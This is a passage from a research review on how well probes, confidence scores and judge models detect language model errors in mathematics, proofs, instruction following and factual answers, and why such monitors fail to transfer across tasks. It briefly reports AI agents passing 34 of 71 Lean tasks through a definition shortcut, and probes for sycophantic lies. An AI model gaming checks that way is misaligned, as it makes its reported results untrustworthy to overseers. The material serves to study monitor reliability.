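Most of these benchmarks no longer challenge the best models. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that by April 2026 frontier models were solving nearly all AIME problems and had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude in November 2026. Frontier models now fail so few GSM8K and MATH problems that a monitor has little to detect, and many of the remaining failures may be errors in the answer key.

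In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied harder failures by giving small Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) almost 36,000 problems near the models' limit. They restarted the model at many points along each wrong solution, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. These counts separate three kinds of failure: problems the model almost never solves, solutions that a single step makes unrecoverable, and near misses, where another attempt from the same point could still succeed.

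A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as its length and how often the model checked or reversed itself, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The activations therefore added much less information beyond the text than the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest, although this text classifier used the whole solution and not just its first step.

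At a threshold of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of near misses but 81% of the failures caused by one unrecoverable step. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the probe tends to give near misses higher risk scores. In the pens example, it would be more likely to flag a model that was still wavering between 44 and 46 than one that had moved on from 44.

The unrecoverable step typically came 70% to 75% of the way through the solution. This is consistent with the early signals that Thoria and colleagues found, because early uncertainty can show that a model is likely to fail before it makes the decisive error. The error itself is harder to find. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps 46% of the time, compared with 47% for a rule that used only the solution's length. The labels are based on few restarts, so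 they may be too noisy to show a better probe's advantage.

Research proofs often have no final number to compare. Ten attempts to prove the same theorem all end with the same statement, whether or not the proofs are valid. A monitor therefore has to read the argument, where the error may be a single sentence. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a proof by Gemini 2.5 Flash that introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result" and then reasoned correctly from it to a wrong conclusion.

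Liu reports how well judge models catch invalid proofs while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The developers chose GPT-OSS-120B as the judge because it is weak at this task. OSVerify, a tool Liu helped develop, uses one agent to propose errors and another to decide whether each is real.

| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research lemmas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
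| Vote of 16 judges | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |

A single judge's scores are zero because it could not keep its false alarms below the limit, so it may still have found errors. The First Proof set has only 35 valid proofs, so the limit allows just one false alarm.

Stronger judges do better, but still miss errors. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a plain judge found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid research proofs. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The tool OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error. This is one case, reported by a developer of the tool, but it shows that twelve favourable verdicts from strong models can all be wrong.

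In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean offers a stricter check than any of these monitors. It tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, so it rejects a slip like 60 − 14 = 44. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that errors can still enter through the statement being proved or the definitions. In one group of AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

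## Which signals reveal an instruction that was not followed?

A true, fluent response can still break an instruction by running over a word limit or leaving out a required phrase. A short program can detect violations of exact constraints like these more reliably than any monitor that estimates risk. Developers mostly have to rely on judge models for constraints on tone or content. Probes detect some violations, but a probe trained on one kind of constraint often fails on another.

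### A comma in a staff notice

Suppose a manager asks a model to tell staff that the office closes at noon on Friday and reopens at nine on Monday. The notice must have fewer than 30 words, include the word "keys" and contain no commas. The model writes:

> The office closes at noon on Friday, so please return your keys to reception before you leave. We reopen on Monday at nine.

The times are right, the notice has 23 words, and it mentions keys. It also has a comma after "Friday".

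A checker for this takes about three lines of code and reports two passes and one failure. The request itself contains all the information the checker needs. On trivia or arithmetic, a program can mark an answer only by comparing it with the correct one, so it is useful for benchmarks but not for live monitoring.

An output probability signal gives one score for the whole notice, and that score may be worse for a correct notice than for an incorrect one. Suppose the model gave each of the 26 tokens a probability of 0.9, including the comma, which English sentences like this one usually have. The average negative log probability is then 0.11. Without the comma, "so" has to come straight after "Friday", and the model might give that word a probability of only 0.08. If nothing else changes, the average rises to 0.20, so the monitor ranks the correct notice as riskier.

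Self-consistency has a similar problem. Ten attempts at the notice could all give the same times, and so agree in meaning, even though half of them contain commas. Ten poems about autumn could all obey the constraints of a request and still say very different things.

A probe has to read activations at particular tokens. The exact answer tokens work well on trivia, but they have no clear counterpart in instruction following. A forbidden comma is a single token, but a missing required word such as "keys" leaves no token to read, and a broken word limit is a property of the whole response. An ordinary probe also outputs only one risk score, so a developer would need a separate probe for each constraint to find out which one the model broke.

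### What a program can't check

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses a common division when training models. A program can check hard constraints, such as length and format, while a judge model checks soft constraints, such as style and coherence. Before a program can check a request, someone has to turn it into code. IFEval supplies the word limit or banned word in a form that a program can read, but a user may write "keep it short", and a model then has to decide what that means first.

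The number of constraints also affects what a monitor should measure. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints. With eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7% of the time, but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. If a failure means at least one broken constraint, a monitor that flags every response to these eight-constraint prompts will be right 94% of the time without distinguishing failures from successes. A separate score for each constraint is much more useful because it shows which constraints a response broke.

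The constraints do not fail independently. If every constraint had the same 40.7% chance of success, regardless of the model and the other constraints, fewer than 0.1% of responses would meet all eight. The actual figure is over 70 times higher. Differences between strong and weak models probably explain much of this, since a strong model often meets all eight.

A checker can also pass a response that fails the underlying task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints that the model's successful solution had met, such as using certain words. In one test, eight models had to include 1 to 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematical problems. They met over 94% of the keyword constraints on average, but solved only 84% of the problems. A keyword checker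 would miss nearly all of these mathematical errors.

Some of this loss comes from rewording the problems rather than from the constraints. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded problems to make them longer without adding any constraint. Qwen2.5-7B, which had solved all of the original problems, solved 92.7% of the reworded ones and 86.5% of those with five constraints. Rewording alone therefore accounts for about half of its loss, and for about half or more with four of the other five models in this control, although Qi and colleagues describe the drop from rewording as negligible.

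### Probes and uncertainty in 2024

Two papers from 2024 tested whether a model's internal state or its uncertainty reveals that it did not follow an instruction. Both used small open-weight models and prompts based on IFEval.

*Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) used linear probes to predict whether a response would follow an instruction, based on the model's activations at the point where the response begins. The probes' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing, on new types of instruction. A probe trained on keyword requirements, for instance, could handle a keyword requirement in a new piece of writing but would be of little use for a ban on commas.

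Moving the activations along the probe's direction made the models comply more often than random changes did, so the direction has some influence on behaviour. But Heo and colleagues found that the direction was related more to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or the instruction was. That may help explain the poor transfer, because wording that helps a model with one type of instruction may not help with another.

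*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that existing uncertainty methods performed near chance on IFEval. The methods are also hard to compare on this benchmark because response length is confounded with compliance. A signal that depends on length can therefore appear to detect violations, or miss them, for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

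The researchers therefore built a controlled test with separate sets of obvious and subtle violations. The methods struggled most with the subtle ones. Probes on internal states did somewhat better than the others but were still inadequate there. A notice that ignores the request altogether is much easier to catch than one with a stray comma, and a stronger model's remaining failures are more likely to be subtle.

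### Is there one signal for compliance?

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for a single internal signal that a model is doing what the prompt asked. A probe that found such a signal should work on every type of constraint. The study used three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and nine types of constraint, including word count, JSON format, banned words, topic, sentiment and formality. They trained a specialist probe for each type and a general probe on all nine together.

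The general probe was less accurate than the average specialist in every model, with 0.72 against 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 against 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. These figures are averages over all layers and positions, including many where no probe works well. The best linear probes reached about 0.85 to 0.95 when applied to the response.

The gap in accuracy is modest, and the other experiments give stronger evidence against a shared signal:

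- Specialist probes transferred well between only some pairs of constraints. Llama's topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and banned words, but other probes were of little use outside their own type.
- Removing the information that the general probe relied on hardly affected most specialists, so they must have been using something else.
- Character counts, JSON format and banned words became readable in the first layers, while topic, sentiment and formality peaked later. The best layer for a probe therefore depends on the constraint.

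Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that probes stayed near chance until the response began, and conclude that models monitor compliance as they write instead of planning it. Their data can't support this conclusion, because they collected responses in advance instead of having each model answer the prompt in question. They created failures by swapping these responses between prompts, so that a correct 20-word sentence served as a wrong answer to a request for five words. The activations before a response can't contain information about which prewritten text will follow, so probes there are guaranteed to perform at chance. This result doesn't conflict with the early signal in the 2024 probe experiment.

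Swapping responses may also have made many failures unrealistically easy to spot. The required character counts were 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 and 280, so a swapped response was always far from the target. Word counts ran from 2 to 21 in steps of one, which allows near misses. The word-count probes averaged 0.72 to 0.76, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the character-count probes. This could also be because one skill is harder than the other, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that subtle violations are harder to detect.

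### When reasoning changes which constraints fail

Step-by-step reasoning usually helps with mathematics and gives a monitor more text to read, but it can make models worse at following instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason before answering IFEval requests and found that compliance fell for 13 of 14 models. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 90.6% to 90.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

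In the cases that changed, reasoning helped with structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and with unusual lexical ones, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on planning the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that the request had ruled out. A typical failure was an English comment in a response that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

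Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran a cleaner comparison, using Qwen3 models whose built-in reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the share of prompts for which the models met every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, the pass rate fell by less than one point even though 10% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

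With reasoning on, compliance with constraints that require planning across the response, such as counting or coordinating its parts, rose by 5.3 points across the Qwen3 models. Compliance with constraints on exact local form, such as punctuation, fell by 8.5 points. The drop shrank to around 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared only responses of similar length, so much of it is associated with changes in length. The two groups of constraints were defined after looking at the Qwen3 results, so those results were bound to show a difference. But the same split appeared in all four Hunyuan models, which come from a different developer, even though three of them complied slightly more often overall with reasoning on.

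Switching on reasoning is therefore a distribution shift for a monitor, even if the prompts and the model's weights stay the same. A monitor tuned to catch miscounted paragraphs will encounter fewer of them and more stray punctuation, a change that would barely show in the overall failure rate.

Checking the reasoning for signs that the model considered the constraint doesn't help much in telling whether it complied. Senthil Kumar used a search model to score how relevant each reasoning trace was to the constraint. For planning constraints, the correlation between relevance and compliance was about 0.02. Average relevance was highest in cases where the model complied without reasoning but failed with it.

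### Attention to the constraint

A monitor might instead measure how much attention the model pays to the words that state the constraint. Li and colleagues averaged the attention these words received while the model wrote its answer, then compared answers written with and without reasoning. Attention was usually lower after reasoning. Some drop is expected, because attention weights sum to one and a reasoning trace adds many tokens that share them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, though, attention fell further where reasoning lowered compliance than where it raised it, especially in the early and middle layers.

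Qi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in seven models, which attended more to the constraints in failed responses than in successful ones. The gap grew towards the end of the response. They measured attention only in the last four layers and adjusted for the constraint's share of the text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The more important difference is that the first study counted broken constraints as failures, while the second counted wrong answers to mathematical problems that came with constraints. Both results could be true if too little attention to a constraint tends to make a model break it, and too much tends to cause mathematical errors by drawing attention away from the problem. A monitor fitted to broken constraints would treat low attention to the constraint as a sign of risk, so it could rate wrong answers as less risky than correct ones.

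### Judge models on instructions, reasoning and facts

A model can judge its own compliance by rereading its response. Li and colleagues asked each model, after the reasoning step, to keep its response or revise it. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it achieved without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 90.2% to 92.1%. Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 40.7% to 34.9%. Yuan and colleagues found that asking small models to revise mathematical solutions lowered their accuracy. A broken constraint may be easier to find on a second reading than a mathematical error, because the model can compare its response with a rule that is still in the prompt.

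Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, come closest to testing one monitor on all three task families. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, which experts checked for errors. It has three tasks:

- Writing a mathematical problem and its solution to meet several requirements, such as including a certain phrase or using only integers. Errors can be in the reasoning or in following the requirements.
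- Checking each part of a claim against supplied evidence. Most errors here involve reasoning or misuse of the evidence.
- Deciding whether a factual question is answerable or contains a false premise. Errors mostly involve reasoning or wrong facts.

The judges' basic instruction for every task was to say whether the response contained an error. The table covers GPT-4 responses. Each cell gives the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC of the yes/no verdict, calculated from the published precision and recall.

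| Judge | Writing problems | Checking claims | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 41%, 12%, 0.74 | 88%, 1%, 0.55 | 87%, 3%, 0.55 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64%, 3%, 0.66 | 61%, 18%, 0.60 | 74%, 14%, 0.56 |

Both judges did best on the problem-writing task, where about 92% of the faulty responses broke a requirement. This suggests that these judges detect broken instructions more easily than errors of fact or reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because Kamoi and colleagues report results by task and not by type of error, and some of the problem-writing responses also contained faulty reasoning. Human experts did worst on problem writing, where they missed 18% of errors, compared with 5% in claim checking and 14% in answerability, although each figure comes from only 35 responses.

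These judges are more than two years old, and current models would probably miss far fewer errors. AutoMonitor-Bench tested newer judges, but on sycophancy, unsafe responses and loopholes, so its results don't show whether the differences between tasks persist.

None of the probe experiments on instructions, facts or arithmetic trained a probe on wrong trivia answers or wrong sums and then tested it on IFEval, or did the reverse. Such transfer seems unlikely to work, because instruction-following probes scored near chance on new types of instruction within the same task family.

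## Why does a monitor fail when the task changes?

A probe can fail on a new task because errors there shift the model's activations in a different direction. It may also have learned a shortcut, such as the topic or difficulty of a question, that has little to do with errors on the new task. Part of its score may repeat the model's output confidence, so it does badly on tasks where confidence predicts errors poorly. Even if the probe still ranks failures above successes, failures may be so much rarer on the new task that most flags are false alarms. The evidence is most direct for shortcuts. Different error directions probably matter too, but the usual evidence for them, a small cosine similarity between two probes' directions, is weaker than it looks.

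A developer with some labelled answers from both tasks can tell these causes apart.

| Cause | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different direction | The old probe ranks new answers badly, but a new probe on the same activations ranks them well | Train a probe on the new task |
| Shortcut | The old probe ranks badly even on its original task once topic, difficulty and length are held fixed | Test it within groups of similar questions |
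| Output confidence | The probe does well or badly wherever token probabilities do | Test it among answers with equal confidence |
| Different failure rate | AUROC, miss rate and false-alarm rate hold, but fewer flags are justified | Count the failures in a sample |

More than one cause can apply. Naboulsi's truth probe failed on invented citations, while a probe trained on citations did well. This result is consistent with both a different direction and a shortcut.

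### How a probe's angle affects its AUROC

A linear probe scores an answer by how far its activations lie along one direction, $w$. On the new task, the average activations of failures and successes differ by a vector $\delta$. The probe works if $w$ lines up with $\delta$.

Suppose that activations scatter around the two averages with normally distributed noise of the same size, $\sigma$, in every direction. Pick one failure and one success at random. The difference between their risk scores has a mean of $w^\top\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

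$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the classes in units of noise, $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the general version, in which the noise can differ between directions.

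| Class separation | Cosine 1 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| $d = 2$ | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| $d = 6$ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

With $d = 2$, a probe that is 60 degrees off (a cosine of 0.5) has its score fall from 0.92 to 0.76. With $d = 6$, the same error barely lowers the score. This may partly explain why early experiments on true and false statements found wide transfer. Probes often separate such statements almost perfectly, while a probe for a model's own trivia answers scores about 0.85, so a similar change of angle would lower its score more.

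A low score on a new task can therefore come from a small $d$ as well as from a bad angle. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". It was almost perfect on such pairs, but scored about 0.6 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached only about 0.75. The harder task therefore accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.40 drop, and using the probe trained on pairs accounts for the remaining 0.15.

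### What small cosines show

Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between probes trained on their seven datasets. It was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose probes work well on each other's questions. Over all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well a probe transferred was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer ($R^2 = 0.35$).

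Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. These performed as well as ordinary probes, but the activations they used overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks. The overlap was more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They conclude that each task has its own geometry of truth, and that this makes transfer fail.

The data fit this account but don't rule out others. A cosine just below 0.5 is hardly "near-orthogonal", as Azizian and colleagues call it. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 have a good deal in common. More importantly, the formula uses the angle between a probe and the target task's class separation. They measured the angle between two probes, which can be large even when both probes work.

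Suppose failures average 2 units higher than successes on each of two activations, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A probe that reads only the first activation and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine similarity of zero, but both have an AUROC of 0.92. Sparse probes can differ in the same way. When several activations carry nearly the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to keep one of them, and probes trained on different data may keep different ones.

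Activations that hardly vary can also make the cosine between two probes misleading. If the second activation is the same for every answer, a probe with weights of 1 and 1 ranks the answers exactly as a probe with weights of 1 and −1 does, although the cosine between them is zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model represents a feature and the direction a probe needs to read it can be almost perpendicular, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

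The training data can also skew a probe's direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) shows how a feature correlated with truth pulls a trained classifier away from the truth direction. If wrong answers in one dataset happen to be longer, a probe trained on it will partly track length, and its cosine similarity with probes from other datasets will fall even if the model represents errors the same way in all of them.

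Most tasks form separate clusters in Azizian and colleagues' map of the activations, but this separation alone can't spoil a linear probe's ranking within a task. Moving all of a task's activations by the same amount adds the same number to every risk score, so their order doesn't change. The shift can still ruin a threshold. For example, a monitor with $d = 2$ and a threshold halfway between the classes misses 16% of failures and flags 16% of successes. If every score drops by one unit of noise, it misses 50% and flags 2%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92.

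### A cosine that takes the data into account

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, respond to Azizian and colleagues directly. They argue that plain cosines give too much weight to directions in which activations barely vary. Their data from Llama 3.3 70B effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 available dimensions. They therefore weighted the cosine by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations on the target task:

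$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\, b}}$$

This weighted cosine predicted a probe's AUROC on another dataset with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In a follow-up with other models, layers and subjects, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that the weighted cosine's $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in every condition, while the plain cosine's ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

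The weighted cosine explains less than it seems to from these numbers, because it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target's answers. If one probe ranks those answers well and the other gives them similar scores, the other must rank them well too. Computing it also requires a probe trained on labelled answers from the target, and a developer could just as easily use those labels to measure the old probe's AUROC. Still, the result shows that a low plain cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

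In another experiment, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on all their types of truth and lying together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this. The first five probes had directions perpendicular to one another, and each was highly accurate on every type. After removing these directions and some partly shared ones, they could still train probes that did well on one type but scored close to chance on the others.

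A model therefore has both general and task-specific directions, and a probe trained on one task can mix them. How well the probe transfers depends on that mix, and can also change when the model is trained further. On sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, probes trained on ordinary truths reached 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version.

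These experiments used true and false statements and several kinds of lying. A model that miscalculates a sum isn't lying, so a direction shared by all of these datasets might still be useless for detecting arithmetic mistakes.

### A reversed finding

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) originally offered some of the clearest support for separate correctness directions in *Correctness Is a Direction*, but later revised most of it. For each dataset, they averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers over 50 questions and used the result as a probe. They tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), biology questions from the exam set MMLU, and TruthfulQA. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. They concluded that models store different kinds of correctness in independent parts of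 activation space, and that these directions beat output probabilities by a wide margin.

The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. According to its new abstract, directions from different knowledge benchmarks agree, except for TruthfulQA's, which remains nearly orthogonal to the rest. The output baseline also outperforms the activations in all 36 comparisons on knowledge questions.

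The original results showed signs of trouble. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the science direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 points over the output baseline, although its cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16. The biology direction brought no gain. Armstrong and colleagues noted that MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 calibration questions per subject, and a direction estimated from so few examples is very noisy.

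Noise in estimated directions makes the cosines between them too small. If two estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.4 with the true one, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other will be about 0.16. Before concluding that probes from two tasks use different directions, researchers should compare their cosine with that of two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset.

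TruthfulQA probably still differs from the others because its wrong answers are common misconceptions, which resemble the false answers built on real associations that Cheang and colleagues studied.

### Shortcuts: task, difficulty and format

RAGTruth is a set of model responses in which human annotators marked content that the supplied source material did not support. Its three tasks are writing a text from structured data, answering questions and summarising. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial rule on RAGTruth that flags every response written from structured data and passes the rest.

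For Llama 2 7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's attention and internal activations, scored 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70.

The rule works because failures are much more common in data-to-text writing than in the other two tasks. The published precision and recall figures imply 150 test responses per task, with 123 failures in data-to-text writing, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarising. Flagging every data-to-text response therefore catches 123 of the 226 failures and wrongly flags only 27 of the 224 successes.

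ReDeEP's scores within each task suggest that it benefits from the same difference:

| Model | Data to text | Questions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For every model, the combined score is higher than the score on any single task. A detector can achieve this by giving data-to-text responses higher scores overall, even if it can barely separate good from bad responses within that task.

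A probe can easily find the shortcut. The structured data are in JSON, and a linear probe on Llama 2 7B's activations recognised prompts with JSON perfectly. This doesn't prove that every detector uses the format. Ordinary linear probes still scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each of the three tasks, so they had learned something about the failures themselves, but the mix of tasks contributed a lot to their combined score of 0.80. The detectors' performance did not transfer to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where all five that Dubanowska and colleagues tested scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

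A probe can also track the difficulty of a question instead of whether the answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sorts questions into categories that the models answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. A probe on the activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, such as the category. Within one category the difference was 3.0 points, and within another it was −2.5, about the size of the random variation between test runs. A probe that only recognised the category would have looked like a good monitor on the full set but would have been little use on questions of equal difficulty.

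A trivia probe could rely on particular names or topics, as Ashuach and colleagues' tests on names and nouns suggest. It could also rely on response length. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Santilli and colleagues showing that common uncertainty scores correlate with response length, which skews evaluations. Length therefore affects monitors that need no training as well as probes.

A direction that seems to track correctness may mostly track whether an answer is present. In their original experiments, Armstrong and colleagues also computed a direction by comparing activations after a correct answer with activations after no answer. The difference was very consistent from question to question, but it mostly indicated that an answer was there. When they used this direction to choose between four options, Gemma 2 2B got only 28% right, barely above chance, compared with 67% for the direction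 based on right and wrong answers.

Format may also explain why their science direction did not help on TriviaQA. The direction came from short answer options, and they used it to choose among five freely written replies to each question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although picking a correct reply whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the change from short answers to full sentences, but the subject also changed from science to trivia, and they did not test the two changes separately.

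### Why negation reverses a probe

In negated statements, a shortcut and a change of direction can be the same thing. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that activations separate true from false statements along two directions. One always indicates truth, while the other, the polarity direction, does so in ordinary statements but flips when the statement contains "not".

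Let $g$ be the strength of the general signal and $p$ the strength of the polarity signal.

| Statement | General signal | Polarity signal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | $+g$ | $+p$ |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | $-g$ | $-p$ |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | $+g$ | $-p$ |
| Paris is not in France (false) | $-g$ | $+p$ |

On ordinary statements, the two signals always agree, so training on them gives a probe no basis for using one over the other. If the noise is equal in both directions, the best probe weights the signals by their strength. It then gives a true ordinary statement a score of $g^2 + p^2$ and a true negated one a score of $g^2 - p^2$. If the polarity signal is stronger, the second score is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the signals are equally strong, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements.

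The layer-by-layer results of Poulis and colleagues fit this well. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on ordinary statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions. Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC fell nearly to zero at its lowest, meaning the probes ranked true and false statements almost exactly backwards. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction only 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. A few layers later, the general direction dominated, and the probes worked on negated statements too.

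The two equally strong directions may therefore be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth. A developer who tested the probes only on ordinary statements would miss this, because the probes were already near-perfect on those statements by layer 8.

Wording alone could produce a similar reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only the words of the city statements, without a language model. Its accuracy on the negated versions was 35%, below chance, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries, and negation flipped their labels. But on two of the four transfers examined, the published truth probes did much better than the words-only classifier, so they had not simply learned which words go together.

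The best layer to probe also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could recognise true facts in early to middle layers, but could read arithmetic and counting only in later ones. A layer chosen for a trivia probe may therefore be too early for arithmetic.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the task. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts when the statements appeared alone. When each statement followed the question "Is the following correct?", the same kind of probe ranked simple facts almost perfectly. The question may lead the model to prepare a yes or no, whatever the statement is about, and the probe could be reading that reply. The benefit varied between model families and did not extend to facts that required counting. Like the negation experiments, this one used statements the model read, not answers it wrote.

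### How much of a probe's score is output confidence?

If a probe mostly repeats the model's output confidence, it should transfer about as well as confidence does. That would explain why Orgad and colleagues found so few probes trained on one task that outperformed the logits on another.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured this overlap on ordinary text, mostly from Wikipedia. The probes predicted the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael then removed the part of the relationship between the predictions and the loss that two simpler measures could explain: the highest probability the model gave to any token, and the overall size of the activations.

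Across 14 models, this control removed an average of 60% of the correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%. In GPT-2, at the low end, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Also controlling for the entropy of the model's predictions lowered it to 0.21. In a separate test, a correlation of about 0.14 remained after controlling for a small network trained on the final layer, so the middle layers held some information that the output did not show.

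The remaining signal varied widely between models, from 0.31 for Mistral 7B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B to only 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. In one Pythia model, the signal was strong early in training and had mostly disappeared by the end, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text.

This extra signal may not transfer well either. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on general web text instead of Wikipedia had a correlation of about zero after the same controls. Carmichael also reports that, at a 20% flag rate, a Wikipedia probe used on question answering without further training caught about one in eight of the errors that a confidence monitor missed. Flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five of those errors, so this figure alone is no evidence that the probe helps.

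Predicting token loss is also different from predicting whether an answer is correct. Token loss depends by definition on the probability the model gave to the actual token, so we would expect it to be strongly linked to confidence, but a model can be confident about every word of a false answer.

Results on actual answers don't follow Carmichael's ranking of models. When Li and colleagues added activations to their cybersecurity monitor, Llama 3.1 8B gained more than Qwen 2.5 7B on both tasks, even though Llama had almost no extra signal in Carmichael's test. Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions was also the only one of the four gains to meet their stricter requirement that the whole confidence interval lie above 0.02.

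Output confidence can't fully explain the performance of Orgad and colleagues' probe on every task. On Winogrande's pronoun questions, the logit signal was useless, so the probe must have used something else. On trivia, the logits came closer to the probe, so much of the probe's score could come from confidence. But this overlap doesn't show that the probe only picks up output confidence. Missing knowledge may lower the model's confidence and also leave a separate trace in its activations, in which case controlling for confidence would remove part of a real signal.

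### When the ranking holds but the failure rate changes

A monitor can rank answers just as well on the new task and still become much less useful. Let $m$ be the miss rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of answers that are failures. The share of flags that are justified, the precision, is

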